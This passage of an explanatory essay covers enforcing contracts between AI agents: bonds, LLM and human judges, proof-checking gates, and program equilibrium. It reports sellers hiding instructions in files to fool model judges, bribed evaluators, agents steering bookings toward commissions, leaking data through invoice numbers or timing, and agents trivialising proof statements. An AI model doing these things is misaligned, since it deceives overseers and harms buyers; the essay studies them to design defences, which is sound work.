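| Customer service, GLM-4.7-Flash | 16.3% | 0% | 14.6 |
| The same, with consent recorded | 62.6% | 0% | None |
| Customer service, Qwen3-30B | 19.2% | 8.3% | 26.8 |
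| The same, with consent recorded | 57.6% | 8.3% | None |

A better record can therefore replace a bond worth more than twice the price. The bond of 26.8 would also leave a careful seller with an expected profit of only 0.9. These rates are rough, since the two customer-service false-alarm figures come from just 41 and 12 clean runs, and language models supplied most of the ground-truth labels. The tests can also be too literal. One flagged an email of hotel details to a user's wife because she wasn't on the list, even though the user had asked the agent to send it and had given her address.

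### People and language models as judges

Automatic tests need terms that a program can evaluate, but a contract can rely on people to judge vaguer ones. UMA, a blockchain service that settles bets on the prediction market Polymarket, keeps costs down by holding a vote only when someone objects to an answer. One person posts an answer with a bond, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, usually two hours to two days. According to Kota, people challenge about 1.5% of answers. Holders of UMA's tokens vote on those cases and lose money if they vote for the losing side.

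A vote can't clarify an unclear term. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. Traders staked over $200 million. He then appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders considered a suit and others did not. The token holders voted "no", which infuriated traders who had bet on "yes". A contract that requires "careful" labels could easily lead to the same kind of dispute over what "careful" means.

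It is also hard to say how often such votes are right, as Schwartzbach pointed out in 2020 about Kleros. Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with the majority, so they have a reason to vote as they expect others to, and nobody had measured how often the majority was right.

Language models are faster and cheaper. Kota had three models, all small or old by now, settle 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, using the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.4%. Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models changed correct answers in response to confident but wrong ones. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically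 and sending the rest to people, which seems sensible for agents' contracts too.

Wen and colleagues gave five models a harder test, asking them to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models agreed with the token holders' vote between 71.4% and 89.6% of the time. Agreement with a vote is weaker evidence than accuracy. The models could also search the web, and the only restriction was an instruction to ignore anything published after the decision.

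A model judge also reads whatever the seller submits, so a seller can hide an instruction in the file to approve the work. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks on model judges succeeded 25.3% to 45.7% of the time even against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which resisted attacks better than other models in the test but are now old. If the labelling job's judge normally caught 80% of careless work, an attack with a 45.7% success rate would cut that to 43%. The withheld price would then fall slightly short, and the buyer would need a bond of about 0.4.

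That small figure depends on the judge and on how its developer configures it. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the wording of the judge's prompt alone can shift its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. Judges were easier to fool on tasks such as translation than on mathematics and logic.

### Bribing the judge

The seller could also bribe the evaluator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, lists this among the threats to evaluators in ERC-8183. An attacker could also run both the seller and the evaluator, or create many fake evaluators in the hope that the buyer picks one.

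A bond makes this problem worse. A careless seller that expects to fail the check would pay up to 10 for a false pass if only the price is at stake, but up to 16 if it has also posted a bond of 6. One proposal in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* is to assign evaluators at random and have each post a stake. The stake must exceed what the evaluator could gain from corruption, and by a lot if corruption is hard to prove. With a one in ten chance of exposure, deterring a bribe of 16 on a job worth 10 takes a stake of 160.

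Crapis and colleagues suggest relying on either stakes or reputation for valuable jobs, and recommend ERC-8004, a public registry where clients rate agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registry's first months on three blockchains and found that clients could not yet rely on its ratings. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake accounts. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was at most about five cents. Another registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in May 2026.

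### Who is liable when an agent breaches

If the contract produces the wrong result, the losing side may still want to go to court. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so it can't be the defendant. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that US courts must hold a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legal person responsible.

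In the labelling job, the seller's principal is the obvious candidate to bear the loss, and it may then try to recover that loss from the company that supplied the model. It may not recover much, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, as Hua and colleagues note.

Some companies instead give the agent its own legal entity. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported in 2026 that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and carried out a deal through the companies ClawBank and Shodai. According to the companies, the agents agreed on the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, signed electronically, and linked the signed document to a smart contract. ClawBank's founder said the agents' only instruction was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. The agents chose to trade a logo, in a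 deal with a single milestone.

The deal used a Ricardian contract, an idea Ian Grigg introduced in 1996. It records the same agreement as prose that a court can read and as data that a program can act on. If the program does something the parties never intended, a judge can consult the prose. The parties still have to decide which version takes precedence when the two disagree, and neither can be used to determine whether a logo is good. Incorporating an agent gives the other side a company to sue, but that company may own very little. Like the seller that has only 6 to lose, it can promise more than it can pay, so incorporation doesn't remove the need for a bond.

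### Locked money and irreversible mistakes

While the labelling job runs, the buyer can't spend its 10 and the seller can't spend its bond of 6. The interest lost over a single day is trivial, but the bonds limit how many jobs a seller can take at once. A seller that wants to run 50 such jobs at the same time needs 300 in bonds, and a newcomer with only 6 can take one job at a time, however good its work is.

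Hua and colleagues reduce the burden by letting one reserve back promises to many users. In their example, a company deposits enough for ten payouts. An eleventh user with a valid claim must wait until the company adds money. A dishonest company could also provoke breaches in its own sessions and claim the payouts before its real victims do. Everyone could see the empty reserve, so the company would lose its reputation and the trick would probably work only once.

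Automatic payments are also hard to undo. In their 2020 law article *Bot Contracts*, Gerhardt and Thaw stress that nobody can reverse a smart contract once its conditions are met, even if one side agreed because of fraud. A court could normally cancel a deal made through fraud. Their conclusion that courts can offer no remedy goes too far, because a court can still order a known company to return the money, though this helps little if the money went to an anonymous account.

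Developers can allow for corrections by giving an administrator the power to replace the program. The sample code for ERC-8183 does this, and it also lets the administrator change the platform's fee during a job, up to the whole payment. The buyer and seller then have to trust the administrator, although smart contracts were supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

### Flaws in the code

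The same sample code shows how easy it is to make a mistake, because it omits a check that the standard's text requires. The buyer must state the expected price when it pays, so that the seller can't raise the price just beforehand. A contract copied from the sample would charge whatever price the seller had just set, up to the amount the buyer had authorised it to take.

AI agents can now find and exploit many flaws in contract code. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2026. The 541 thefts totaled about $1.1 billion, with a median of $49,000. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, scored 37.5% at locating and classifying the flaw, 43.7% at exploiting it and 23.4% at repairing it. Across 200 exploit cases, it made $57.4 million in simulated profit at a cost of $2.39 per case.

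By contrast, five agents in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), published three months earlier, failed to exploit any of 22 real incidents. CyberChainBench made the exploit task easier by telling agents which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. The thefts were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Still, each attempt costs a few dollars, so an attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

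In the ERC-8183 sample, a single contract holds the money for every job on the platform, so one flaw could expose all of it. The combined money is also a more attractive target than the 16 held for one labelling job, which would hardly be worth the effort of stealing.

Developers can use the same agents to look for flaws before they publish a contract. Repairing a published contract is harder, and a careless repair can do as much damage as the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also let legitimate transactions through. Only 153 of the 541 contracts had the upgradeable design needed to install a patch, and that design usually means trusting whoever can upgrade the contract.

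## Contracts that block forbidden actions before they run

A gate, the kind of guard program mentioned at the start, runs an action only if the agreed clauses allow it, whereas bonds and escrows only move money after a breach has happened.

### Gates with fixed rules

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) describes a security firm whose agent looks for weaknesses in a client's website. The agent may test any subdomain of example.com with at most 10,000 requests of two read-only kinds, and may report only to one dashboard. Before each request, the gate checks the target, the type of action, the remaining budget and the destination of any data. If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another domain, the gate blocks the next request. If a malicious page instructs the agent to send its findings to an attacker, the gate can block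 this without detecting the manipulation, because the attacker's address is out of scope.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how well such gates work. They had a language model turn written company policies into rules, then put the resulting gate in front of a customer-service agent in simulations of an airline and a shop. The gate cut the share of changes to customers' records that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the rule that agents must ask customers to confirm changes, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%. The number of compliant changes stayed about the same in the airline (119 without the gate and 113 with it) and rose in the shop, so the gate did not reduce violations by stopping useful work. Each decision took microseconds.

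A fixed rule can also be too strict and too loose at once. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues used a rule that the agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or had paid before. Attacks had succeeded 46.5% of the time without the rule, but none got money to the attacker's account with it in place. However, the rule also blocked a bill payment that the user had asked for, because the account number appeared only in the bill. And in 8 of 288 attacks, it allowed the agent to send an unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before.

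### Asking the agent for a proof

Fixed rules have to be simple enough for the gate to apply unaided. In the travel contract described earlier, a family allows an agency's agent to spend 2,000 euros on a three-night trip. A limit of 600 euros a night would keep the total within budget, but it would block a trip with nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which add up to only 1,900. A running total would solve this problem, but more complicated clauses may have no simple rule that allows every safe action.

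Ciliberto and colleagues therefore give the hard part to the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, the agent attaches a proof to every tool call. The proof is a mathematical argument, in a formal language, that the call will keep the contract. A gate called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The contract has these parts:

- The state records the facts that matter, such as money committed, hotels booked and who has received the passport.
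- The clauses are conditions that the state must satisfy at every moment.
- The view is the part of the state that the agent can see. It leaves out the contents of the passport, for example.
- Each tool has a model, which describes everything that could happen while the tool runs.
- A control step, which the Airlock runs by itself between calls, starts the contract, watches for changes and ends the contract when necessary.
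- A test determines whether the contract is still active.

Write *C*(*s*) for "state *s* satisfies the clauses" and *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) for "a call with input *i*, starting in *s*, could lead to *s′*". The agent sees a view *v*. For every active state *s* that fits *v* and satisfies *C*, it must prove that

(there is some *s′* with *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*)) and (for every *s′*, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) then *C*(*s′*)).

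The second half means that nothing the call could lead to, even midway, breaks a clause. The first half is needed because if a tool's model had no outcomes for some input, "every outcome is safe" would be true simply because there were none.

The world can change while the agent is writing its proof. The agent therefore chooses how many control steps may pass before the call runs, and its proof must cover every change that could happen during those steps.

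Control steps matter most when costs keep rising between calls. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and rents computers that together cost up to 2 a minute and take up to 5 minutes to shut down. The clause must reserve 10 for the shutdown, so the bill can't exceed 90 before the shutdown starts. If the control step checks the bill once a minute, it has to start the shutdown once the bill passes 88.

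### One booking accepted, another refused

Besides the spending cap, the contract lets only the consulate receive the passport. It translates the family's wish to stay somewhere nice into a requirement that every booked hotel have a recorded rating of at least 7. Its goal is three booked nights and a granted visa.

The agency's agent asks the agreed language model to rate Hotel Aurora, and the model gives it an 8. The agent then asks to book the first night for at most 900. According to the tool's model, the booking may fail and cost nothing, or succeed and commit up to 900. The agent's proof shows that spending stays below 2,000 either way, that the rating is high enough, and that nobody new receives the passport. The Airlock accepts the proof and books the room.

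The agent prefers Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, and tries to book a room there before the hotel has a rating. The statement it needs to prove is false, so no valid proof exists, and the Airlock blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. A second request returns the same 5, because the contract records the first answer. The agent also can't collect the agency's 300-euro fee while the visa is pending, because it can't prove that it has reached the goal.

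Payments need extra care because a request can time out and still lead to a charge later. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the Airlock records the full spending limit before it sends the payment company a request, and keeps that entry even if no reply comes. The amount charged then never exceeds the recorded amount, provided the payment company respects the limit. If the Airlock waited for a receipt before recording the spending, the agent could spend the same money twice.

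### Why checking is easier than finding

Finding a proof may take many failed attempts, but a finished proof contains every step, so the checker only has to confirm that each one follows the rules. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Checking proofs lets the Airlock enforce clauses that it could not evaluate itself. For some kinds of clause, no program can decide in every case whether a call is safe, so a gate without proofs would have to refuse some safe calls or risk allowing unsafe ones. The Airlock can accept any call that comes with a valid proof, and Ciliberto and colleagues show that no safe gate working from the same view and tool models could allow more calls. The proof can come from any source, including a separate AI system, because a wrong proof fails the check. The proof concerns only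 the call, so nobody needs to inspect the agent's program.

The Airlock itself must write the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case where AI agents submitting proofs changed the notation so that a difficult statement became trivial. The checker would be right to accept such a proof, but the proof would show nothing about the call.

The theorems have machine-checked proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, and the code is public. But Ciliberto and colleagues don't report how long agents take to find proofs, how often requests expire before a proof is found, or what a whole job costs. The travel contract needs only simple arithmetic and a few comparisons, which existing tools can handle. For harder clauses, delay and expense are the likelier obstacles. *NOMOS* makes decisions in microseconds, but its gate never waits for a proof, so its timings don't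 help estimate either.

### The guarantee and its seven assumptions

The main theorem is that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. This follows because the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, every control step and every call with an accepted proof preserves them, and nothing else changes the state between these steps.

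Two more guarantees cover how the contract ends. The agency gets its fee only if the goal had been reached when the payment began. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either the payment or the closing procedure, which includes any refund, by that deadline.

The full result depends on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the family's trip |
|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It accepts only proofs of true statements |
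| The tool models are complete | The booking model includes every possible fee and failure |
| The start and control steps are safe | The contract starts only if the clauses hold, and the Airlock's own actions keep them true |
| The Airlock runs as designed | It makes exactly the call whose proof it checked |
| The records match the world | Recorded spending covers everything the payment company charges |
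| The clauses are adequate | If the records satisfy the clauses, the family has the protection it specified |
| The agent is isolated | It can't reach the passport or the money except through the Airlock |

The first four are enough to guarantee that the records satisfy the clauses. The next two extend this guarantee to the real money and passport. Isolation makes the result hold for every agent, including a malicious one, so the parties can examine the system once and reuse it with different agents.

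Several of these assumptions depend on other companies. If the payment company adds a charge above the agreed limit, the family can go over budget even though every proof was correct. If the agent runs on a model provider's computers, the provider receives whatever the agent sees. Checking tool calls does not prevent this, so the parties have to decide whether to allow it.

### When the clauses miss the intention

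Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could book a flight to Rome in May and a hotel in Milan in June, and the bookings would satisfy the contract with valid proofs even though the trip would be useless.

The family could add a clause requiring the hotel booking to be in the city where the flight lands and to start on the day it lands. The flight could still arrive at 23:50, after reception has closed. Another clause could cover late arrivals, but it would not help if the hotel was closed for repairs.

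Economists and lawyers call such agreements incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why they are normal. People can't foresee everything, and writing a clause for every possibility costs more than it is worth. Outsiders can't verify some facts. The parties may also leave a question open because they expect to know more later, or one side may keep quiet about a gap that benefits it.

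Incomplete contracts between people still work because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who are each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The person walks around it, knowing that an employer would object and might charge for the damage.

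A gate enforces only the written clauses. A capable language model may well understand that the family wants a usable trip, but the Airlock can't require it to act on that understanding. The parties can appoint a person or a model to judge some questions, as they do with hotel ratings, but they must know in advance which questions to send.

### Getting help with the drafting

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using "formalizer" agents to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for bad outcomes the clauses would allow. For the trip, a formalizer might show the family the Rome flight and the Milan hotel and ask whether they would accept that. This is a sensible way to find gaps, since people often notice a bad example more easily than a missing condition. Each side would want its own formalizer, because the other side may propose clauses that favour itself in ways that are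 hard to notice. Nobody has tested the proposal with this kind of contract.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that models translating ordinary language into formal specifications got the syntax right more than 90% of the time but the meaning right much less often. Simple rules are easier to translate. In *ActPlane* (2026), agents turned 607 written policies into enforceable rules in 34 minutes, but about three quarters needed at most two clauses, and two thirds of all clauses only sent a notification.

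Faulty rules can stop an agent from working at all. In *NOMOS*, automatic checks had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One policy required the agent to verify a customer's identity before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer's identity was verified, including the two tools for verifying it. A much larger model also wrote faulty rules, so using a better model doesn't remove the need for checks.

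Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use one model to write rules and another to criticize them, along with an automatic check for errors and contradictions. In recordings of agents working with medical records, a gate enforcing these rules would have stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which an agent tried to change a record, even though those agents already had hand-written safeguards. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the written policy. But some rules may also be too strict, and recorded agents can't ask for a missing confirmation and try again after being blocked. The researchers warn that developers may switch off a gate that gets in the way too often.

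*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every requirement in the original text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. This would catch clauses that the model left out or invented, but not requirements that the family never wrote down.

In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), Wijayakoon, Dong and colleagues had four models from 2024 turn five legal agreements into 20 complete smart contracts. With the help of two lawyers, they mapped the sequences of events that each agreement allowed, then calculated what share of those sequences the code reproduced in the right order.

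| Agreement | Sequences in the agreement | Share reproduced by the code |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 3 | 100% for all four models |
| Pizza delivery | 3 | 33% to 67% |
| Meat sale | 12 | 24% for all four models |
| Terms for a digital currency | 12 | 0% to 50% |
| Energy trading | 24 | 0% to 4% |

All the models produced valid code, so the errors were again in what the code meant. Three left out the currency issuer's power to pause the system and scored zero on that agreement because every sequence in it ended with a pause. That score is rather harsh for a single omission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the pause and reproduced half the sequences, but 57% of what its code could do had no basis in the agreement. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because it finds missing powers and unwanted extras that can't be found by checking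 whether the code runs.

### Which promises suit a gate

A gate can block an action that would break a promise, but it can't force an agent to act or judge work that never passes through it. The labelling job contains promises of both kinds:

| The seller's promise | What a gate can do |
|---|---|
| Spend at most 5 of the buyer's money on computing | Block any payment that could exceed the limit |
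| Leave the original records unchanged | Block any attempt to edit them |
| Share the records with nobody | Block transfers to unapproved addresses |
| Deliver by 18:00 | Refund the buyer at 18:00 |
| Label carefully | Withhold payment if a sample fails the test |
| Warn the buyer promptly about problems | Nothing, because staying silent uses no tool |

David and colleagues' guarantee about sharing does not cover information hidden inside a permitted message or signals sent through the timing of messages. For example, a seller that is allowed to email the buyer's accountant could hide a customer's address in an invoice number.

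Adding more measurable clauses can make effort and quality worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on earlier economic work about teachers. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a bonus for fast delivery might lead the seller to label less carefully.

Good faith is even harder to enforce. Suppose two hotels have ratings of 7 and 9, and only the first pays the agency a commission. The agent can prove that either booking satisfies the contract, so it can choose the worse hotel. The family could require the agent to book the highest-rated hotel within their budget, but the agent would still choose which hotels to have rated.

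The gate also controls only what passes through it. The Airlock can keep the passport from the agency's staff as well as from the agent, because it holds the passport. But if the staff already know when the family will be away, the Airlock cannot stop them from telling someone by telephone.

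## Programs that read each other's code before acting

A gate checks each action as an agent attempts it. Before acting, two agents could instead show each other the programs that will choose their actions. Game theorists study this as a program game. Each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other player's program and returns an action. The players then get the payoffs for that pair of actions.

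In Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, neither player gains by replacing only its own program. In symbols, let *u*₁(*p*, *q*) be the first player's payoff when it submits program *p* and the second player submits *q*. The pair (*p*, *q*) is an equilibrium if

*u*₁(*p*, *q*) ≥ *u*₁(*p′*, *q*) for every program *p′*,

and the same holds for the second player.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's switch from cooperating to defecting doesn't affect what its partner does. In the program game, a player must submit a different program to switch, and the partner's program can read the new code and respond. Programs can therefore cooperate even in a single round.

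### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to two papers from the 1980s that predate Tennenholtz's proof that two copies of it form an equilibrium. A program can't contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would need to contain another copy, but it can reconstruct its own text with a standard trick called quining.

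With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player that switched gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching.

This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the programs' exact text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing a comment is enough to break it. Comments don't affect what a program does, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and get 1 each. A version in Python would also defect against a version in C++. Real software changes constantly, and an updated agent could no longer cooperate with one still running the previous version.

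The players could agree beforehand on a list of acceptable programs, but the list wouldn't help with strangers. A better program would work out what the other one does. It could run the other program and copy its action, but if the other program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Researchers have found two ways around this, one based on proofs and the other on simulations that sometimes stop early.

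### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for a proof in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so the system can express statements about what they do.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because the statement it tries to prove is false and a sound system proves only true statements. For the same reason, no program can exploit FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, it has a proof that its partner cooperates too, so it never gets 0 and its partner never gets 5.

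When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. The result is harder to see here because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both must defect. Critch got this wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch had seen try the question.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*p* for "*p* has a proof". Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true", it can prove *p* itself:

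□(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*

A sound system can prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p* is true" only for statements *p* that it can already prove. This is surprising because the claim sounds like something a reliable system could prove about any statement. But if a system could prove it for "1 = 2", the system could also prove that 1 = 2, and it would be unsound.

For the two FairBots, let *A* be "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument has four steps:

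1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*. Likewise, □*A* → *B*. Both follow from the code, so the system can prove them.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" gives a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
3. Together, these steps give □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Neither has to go first, because each reasons about the other's code without running it. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have identical source code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do many pairs that use different formal systems.

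FairBot scores 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates and scores 5.

### Limits on the length of a proof

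If no proof exists, a FairBot with unlimited time searches forever. A usable version has to stop eventually, so it considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Later papers call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate if *k* is large enough.

The limit on proof length can change the outcome of even a simple game. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a counterpart to DupocBot called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Suppose the other program always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot can't write down even the simple proof of this, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it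 finds the proof and defects.

For simplicity, Critch and colleagues have their programs look for a proof by checking every possible text in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ texts of just 100 characters, so nobody could run this search. Real theorem provers use shortcuts, and the researchers expect their results to hold for those provers too.

Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though the program sounds more generous than DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists when two copies play each other. The same argument guarantees a proof of defection between two copies of CupodBot, because CupodBot defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

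The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until November 2026, when *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues) settled it for a specific proof system based on Peano Arithmetic. For every value of *k*, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

The argument uses a symmetry between DupocBot and CupodBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. When the two programs play each other, CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of whatever DupocBot does. Exactly one of them cooperates, and it must be CupodBot, because no program can exploit DupocBot.

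Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, the language that Ciliberto and colleagues used for their contract theorems. The full formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over about two months. It also shows that Critch and colleagues were wrong about one example, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everybody. If the program finds a proof of that statement, it defects, and the statement is then true because the program doesn't cooperate. Löb's theorem therefore applies again, so the statement is provable and the program defects.

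If specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, an agent's owner could easily do so too. An owner who chose CupodBot because it cooperates by default would get a payoff of 1 against another CupodBot and 0 against DupocBot.

When proofs have a length limit, it is unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates with itself, because the answer depends on an unsolved question in logic. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. If the partner also searches for proofs, it would defect only because its search fails. PrudentBot would then have to prove that no proof of up to *k* characters exists, which may take more than *k* characters. Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem by using stronger axioms for this part, but that doesn't get around a length limit. Nine of the 78 pairings in Duclaux and colleagues' main set of twelve programs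 depend on questions of this kind.

### Cooperating after a simulation

Simulation can also work if the chain of simulations is sure to end. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its simulated move.

When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping with "cooperate". The chain of simulations eventually ends, and every level above the last copies the level below it, so both players cooperate. Each player's chain has 1/ε runs on average, including the player's own.

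A constant defector meets cooperation with probability ε and gets 5. The rest of the time, its partner copies its defection and it gets 1. On average it earns

5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

| ε | Average runs per player when two such programs meet | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 |

A constant defector therefore earns no more than a cooperator's 3 as long as ε is at most one half. But a program that defects only some of the time can do better. If it cooperates with probability *q*, its partner cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and it earns

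1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*²

With ε = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5, this comes to 3.125. Cooperating every time is the best reply only when ε is one third or less, so the safe limit on ε for these payoffs is lower than the limit found by considering only a constant defector.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. The same method turns other repeated-game strategies into programs for a single game, and Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

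Simulation works even on programs too complicated to prove anything about, such as those that contain a neural network. However, the simulating agent needs a complete working copy of the other agent, including any private data that affects the other agent's choice, and enough computing power for the extra runs. According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld thinks simulation takes less computation than proof. They reply that a verifier can use even less if it first tries to prove the statements that would cut the loop short.

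A follow-up by Oesterheld, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), shows that the simulating program and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. A designer can therefore choose either one without shutting out agents that use the other. Shutting out other programs was the main problem with requiring exact copies.

### Many equilibria, good and bad

Programs can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation. Tennenholtz proved, roughly, that any achievable outcome can arise in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure when the other tries to minimize its payoff. This is called a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games that theorists knew long before anyone published it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff a player can secure is 1, by defecting.

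This allows some very unequal deals. Suppose the first player submits a program that cooperates half the time and the second submits one that always cooperates, each on the condition that the other program is exactly the one it was written to check for. The first player earns 4 on average and the second earns 1.5. If the second player submits a different program, the first program defects and the second player gets at most 1, so it does better to accept the unequal deal. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a constant defector can't get more than 1.

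Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The players still have to settle on one of the equilibria. If each submits the program for the equilibrium it prefers, neither program finds the code it checks for, and both players get a payoff of 1. Conditioning on the other player's code also lets a program enforce a threat as easily as a promise.

Programs that rely on simulation can sustain a wider range of outcomes if they share a source of randomness, such as a coin toss that both can see. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves a folk theorem for simulating programs with shared randomness. Without it, these programs can still sustain many more outcomes than Oesterheld's original design, but not all those that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

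Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibria a population of programs would reach. They worked out how every pair from a set of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, would play with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each, in the second they both cooperate 11 times in 18 and average 1.5, and in the third they always defect and get 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot at least one time in nine.

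They then started from random mixes of the eight programs and let the better earners spread. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% did. DupocBot often survived alongside the constant cooperator. This mix is risky because a defector could easily invade a population made up only of constant cooperators. No program in the set could earn more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot itself.

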